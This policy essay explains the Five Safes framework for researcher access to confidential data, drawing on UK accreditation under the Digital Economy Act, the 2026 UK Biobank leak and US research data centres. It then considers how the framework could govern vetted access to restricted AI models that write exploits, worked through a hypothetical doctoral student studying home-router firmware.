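"Safe" is a matter of degree here. Desai and colleagues borrow a comparison with a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders that adjusts the sound on a stereo. An office can lower one slider if it raises others. When data are open, the office has no control over users, so the data themselves must not reveal anything confidential. A secure facility can offer detailed records because it controls everything else.

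Desai and colleagues recommend answering each question separately and then judging the plan as a whole. For example, whether a dataset is suitable for disease research does not depend on which computer the researcher will use. If no secure computer exists, the plan fails even though the research is still appropriate.

### One applicant under the Digital Economy Act

The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows British public bodies to share de-identified records for research in the public interest, though it excludes data held to provide health services or adult social care. For example, an economist at a British university might want to use linked school and earnings records to study how the minimum wage affects young people.

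The economist first applies for accreditation as a researcher. The current criteria require a degree with substantial maths or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. The Office for National Statistics' *Digital Economy Act 2017*, a consultation closing on 23 October 2026, proposes accepting other kinds of research training or two years of applied experience. She also proves her identity, signs a declaration that she will protect the data, and agrees to appear on a public register.

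She then takes Safe Researcher Training, which ends in a test. Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook describe it in *Teaching researchers about data protection law* as the only course accredited under the Act so far. Desai and colleagues think such training works best when it explains why the rules exist, because researchers who share the data owner's aims are less likely to look for ways around the rules.

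Accreditation lasts five years but doesn't entitle the economist to any data. She needs approval for each project, and the public body that owns the records must also agree. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), the reviewers ask whether a project has public benefit, has analytical merit, is feasible, deals adequately with privacy, and has passed a formal ethical review, such as one by a university ethics board.

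The Act's criteria don't require the economist's employer to vouch for her, but the organisation running the secure environment may require this. The UK Data Service, for instance, has both the researcher and the university sign the user agreement.

She can now run statistical software on the records inside the secure environment. To take out a table or chart, she first sends it to the environment's staff, who check whether a reader could identify anyone from it. A strict rule might require at least ten people in every cell of a table. Desai and colleagues prefer to use such rules as a starting point and let a trained checker make exceptions, because a table that passes the rule can still identify someone and one that fails it can be harmless.

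The Authority also accredits the environments. According to its *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, assessors test them against the controls in ISO 27001, an international security standard. The proposed criteria would also require the environments' operators to accept audits, report suspected breaches without undue delay and set reasonable deadlines for their services. An AI company could set similar requirements for a sponsor.

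### Numbers and waiting times

In its first five years, the panel accredited more than 6,200 researchers, 1,300 projects and 12 environments, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*. The average project review took 19 working days in 2021 and 1.75 in 2025.

Much of the improvement probably came from separating easy cases from hard ones. In 2025 the panel's staff approved 55% of projects themselves, in an average of 0.63 working days. Panel members reviewed the other 45%, which took 3.1 days on average. An AI company or a sponsor with a long queue could easily separate cases in the same way.

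The economist would wait much longer than 1.75 days for her data, because the figure covers only the panel's review. The data owner may take time to agree, and staff may have to prepare the records. The panel was still trying to find out how long the whole process took. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) record the chair's concern that the Authority checked environments' security and capability but got no regular feedback from the researchers who used them.

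### Penalties, and the UK Biobank leak

A researcher who unlawfully discloses personal information obtained under the Act can go to prison for up to two years. But in 2016, Desai and colleagues knew of no national statistical office that had ever pursued a criminal case against a researcher for misusing data. In their experience, researchers worry more about losing access to data, losing funding, or facing a disciplinary hearing.

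The proposed criteria would let the Authority withdraw accreditation for reasons including a dishonest application, a broken data agreement, or carelessness that lets an unaccredited person see identifiable data. The Authority could then tell the environments about the withdrawal, so the researcher could not just move to another one. Researchers may appeal, but under the panel's current terms they must show a procedural failure or similar irregularity, not just argue that the panel judged them wrongly.

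The panel's five-year review shows how much access the system provides, but it gives no count of breaches, so readers can't tell how often the system fails. Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that the next largest group comes from researchers who deliberately ignore rules they find inconvenient but aren't trying to identify anyone.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers and runs its own access scheme outside the Act. It had a serious leak in 2026. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) found that someone had taken de-identified data from its cloud platform and listed it for sale on a consumer website, which broke an agreement with the researchers and their institutions. A minister told Parliament that a loophole had let people download datasets alongside their analysis, according to Parallel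 Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

The charity suspended the individuals and their three institutions, DW reported. It also paused the platform in April, and Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) gave September as the start of a phased reopening. Researchers who had done nothing wrong therefore lost access to it for months. Moran's *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (2026) reports that the charity also tried to recall data that legitimate researchers had downloaded and asked them for assurances that they had deleted it. The charity could not easily verify those assurances.

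### The American centres

The US Census Bureau and its partners run Federal Statistical Research Data Centers at more than 30 universities and other sites. Researchers need an approved project and a background check, and they swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Staff review results before release. The main difference from Britain is that the American system gives outside researchers a legal status close to that of the bureau's own employees, so the oath and its penalties still apply after they change jobs.

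### Researchers abroad or without an institution

British accreditation is of little use to someone in another country. The proposed criteria would require researchers to be in the United Kingdom when they use the data, and environments would have to check for people using a VPN to hide their location. Foreigners can use the American centres, but generally only after living in the United States for three of the previous five years.

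UK Biobank has taken the opposite approach and accepts researchers from around the world. After the leak, the minister defended this policy, saying that thousands of Chinese researchers had worked with such data safely since 2012 and that an earlier suspension for misuse had involved Yale. A researcher's country was evidently a poor guide to whether they would break the rules, although a foreign court may be less willing to help enforce them.

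Desai and colleagues cite Ritchie's proposal for sharing data internationally, in which countries agree on the result they want and each decides how to achieve it. An AI company could similarly require a lab to keep exploits on its own network without requiring an American-style ethics board or a particular brand of equipment.

People without an institution fare slightly better under the British rules than with AI companies. A freelance statistician with enough experience can meet the personal criteria, but still can't use environments that require an employer's signature. Someone who lacks the experience can apply for provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher agrees to supervise them and "take responsibility for all work" they do. This sponsorship by a named person suits a student well, but a self-taught researcher would first have to find somebody willing to take the risk.

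Desai and colleagues also warn against assuming that senior academics are trustworthy. Data professionals they spoke to thought seniority was a poor guide, and possibly a bad sign. Those conversations are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to review a famous professor's lab more lightly than a student's.

### The house of cards

*Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020), the best-known critique of the framework, argues that the five controls depend on one another so heavily that the failure of one can undermine the rest. If an office trusts the wrong person, that person can describe a harmless project and then do something else. They can photograph the screen of a remote secure environment. Even in a locked room, they can memorise a few facts and leave with them, and banning them later doesn't undo the harm.

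Dependence between the two controls can raise or lower the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 researchers would try to steal data and the secure setting stops 90% of attempts. If the controls are independent, 1 researcher in 1,000 succeeds. But the people who try may be unusually good at getting around security. If the setting stops only half of their attempts, 1 in 200 succeeds, five times as many. Now suppose researchers know that staff regularly read the logs, so only 1 in 500 tries. If the setting still stops 90% of attempts, 1 in 5,000 succeeds. Culnane and colleagues make a similar point when they say that regular audits probably produce safer people.

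They also argue that a statistical office can't expect to vet people better than security agencies, which have large vetting budgets and still employ people who betray them. They add that the framework tends to assess risk only once, though a person's motives change over time. Because it doesn't favour strong technical protections over weak ones, an organisation can meet all five criteria with poor security. In their view, the word "safe" encourages this complacency.

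Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard when it means a position on a scale. They agree that an organisation can use the framework badly, and say that one British government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" is meaningless. They also insist that the five controls are not independent.

The reply is convincing about the word "safe" but less so about independence. Desai and colleagues, including Ritchie, titled a section of their paper "Dimensions are independent". They meant that an office can consider each question separately, but a reader could reasonably take the heading to mean that a failure in one control leaves the others intact. Green and Ritchie now say that how well a secure setting works depends on the people in it, which is much of what the critics argued.

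The UK Biobank leak partly supports both sides. Untrustworthy users defeated a platform that relied partly on their good behaviour, as Culnane and colleagues would expect. But the platform let them export whole datasets, so a better check on outputs might have stopped them. After the leak, UK Biobank limited the size of exported files, began monitoring exports daily and started developing an automated "airlock" to hold back participants' data, according to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba*.

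### Proposals for AI in biology

Nobody appears to have published a plan that applies the Five Safes to security researchers' use of AI. The closest work concerns biology, where AI models could help somebody design a dangerous virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes keeping the most hazardous training data for such models in secure research environments organised around the Five Safes. Approved researchers could train models there on isolated machines, with independent checks on anything they take out. The proposal controls access to the data used to train a dangerous model, whereas security researchers need access to a model that has already been trained.

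*Know Your Scientist* (2026) deals with finished models. It proposes that research institutions vouch for their members and accept accountability for vetting them, while software screens the genetic sequences that the models produce and monitors users' behaviour. The proposal includes consequences for negligent oversight, which makes it close to sponsorship. Software can compare a genetic sequence with those of known dangerous organisms. Screening for exploits would be harder in this respect, because a new exploit may not resemble any earlier one.

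*Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI in general, mentions the Five Safes as an existing way to manage research access to data. It also warns that a company that selects researchers by area of expertise may miss useful work it didn't foresee. The British system partly addresses this because its reviewers judge projects by their public benefit, whether or not the data owner foresaw them.

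### A doctoral student and a router

Suppose a doctoral student wants to measure how often a restricted model can turn a suspected flaw in a home router's built-in software into a working exploit. Her university would sponsor her under an agreement with the AI company.

**The project.** The student names the router model, the firmware versions and the manufacturer's security contact. She explains why a simulated flaw wouldn't answer her question, how she will report real ones, and when she will destroy the exploits. Two reviewers from outside her lab, at least one of whom has written exploits, ask the same kinds of questions as the British panel. They consider how a leaked exploit might harm the router's owners instead of considering privacy.

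**The person.** The student proves her identity and takes a course on storing exploits and reporting flaws that ends with a practical test. Because she is a beginner, she gets provisional accreditation, and an experienced researcher takes responsibility for her work. Her doctoral supervisor should not take this role if the supervisor's next paper depends on the results.

**The setting.** The university buys four of the routers and puts them in a locked room, on a network with no route to the internet. The model runs on the AI company's servers, so the room can't be completely isolated. A single gateway computer passes prompts and answers between the student and the company and blocks every other connection. The model's tools run on machines inside the room. The student leaves her phone outside, and her access expires at the end of each day unless she signs in again.

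**The data.** A statistical office limits the detail in its records, and the equivalent here is to limit what the student may attack. The gateway stores a cryptographic hash of each approved firmware file and loads only files that match. She could still paste in code from a different router, so the AI company would also have to check her prompts for unapproved targets. The reviewers could reduce the risk further by approving only old firmware whose flaws the manufacturer has fixed, though some owners will not have installed the update.

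**The outputs.** Nothing leaves the room until a second specialist has checked it, apart from urgent reports to the manufacturer. The specialist might work from a table like this:

| Output | Before the manufacturer releases a fix | After most owners have had time to install it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model succeeded | Anyone, without naming the router | Anyone |
| Description of the flaw | Manufacturer only | Anyone |
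| Exploit that only makes a light blink | Manufacturer only, encrypted | Specialist decides |
| Exploit that takes full control | Stays in the room | Stays in the room |

The specialist needs the discretion that Desai and colleagues recommend for checking statistics. A ban on exporting code would be easier to apply, but it would block a harmless patch and might allow a paragraph explaining exactly how to attack the router. UK Biobank's limit on file sizes would help very little, because a working exploit can fit in a very small file.

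The reviewers could also loosen one control if they tightened another. If the student had to work from home, they might restrict her to the old firmware. If she needed to study unfixed flaws, they could require her to work in the locked room beside a fully accredited colleague. Tighter controls could not make up for doubts about her honesty, because she would see every exploit the model wrote.

### Where the comparison fails

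An economist who memorises a few figures from a secure room can harm a few people, but the student may need to remember only that the router crashes when its login page receives too long a password. She could rebuild the exploit at home in an afternoon, perhaps with a less capable AI model, and use it on every router of that type. Manufacturers reuse code, so it might also work on other routers. Checking outputs prevents accidental leaks and slows theft, but it can't remove what a person has learned.

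A statistical office has the only copy of many of its records, so someone it turns away usually can't get them elsewhere. But the student could look for the same flaw by hand or with an open model, and so could a criminal. Strict controls on the approved route therefore prevent less harm here than they do for tax records, and if they are too slow, honest researchers will go around them.

Delay can also do more harm in security research. A study of the minimum wage is usually just as useful a month later, but attackers may find the router's flaw while the student waits for permission to report it. If she finds it on a Friday evening and the specialist works only on weekdays, the manufacturer won't hear about it until Monday at the earliest. Her project approval should let her send an urgent report straight to the named security contact and copy in the specialist, who can check it afterwards.

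The reviewers could also approve a programme of work instead of a single firmware version. If the manufacturer releases an update every month, approving each version separately would require 12 applications a year. The British panel already accredits some research programmes, and plans to use them more so that researchers do not have to apply again for every hypothesis.

The penalties would also be weaker. Britain's Digital Economy Act makes it a crime to disclose personal information, but no law makes it a crime merely to take an exploit out of an approved room. The Computer Misuse Act punishes people who attack someone else's router or supply a tool for that purpose. If the student only took the exploit out, she would break her university's rules and its agreement with the AI company, and could lose her access and her place on the course.

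That threat may be enough to deter most students, given how seriously researchers take the loss of data. It would deter her much less in the last month of her doctorate, when she no longer needs the model and the university is about to lose its power over her. Even if the room closed the day after she left, she would still know how to attack the router.
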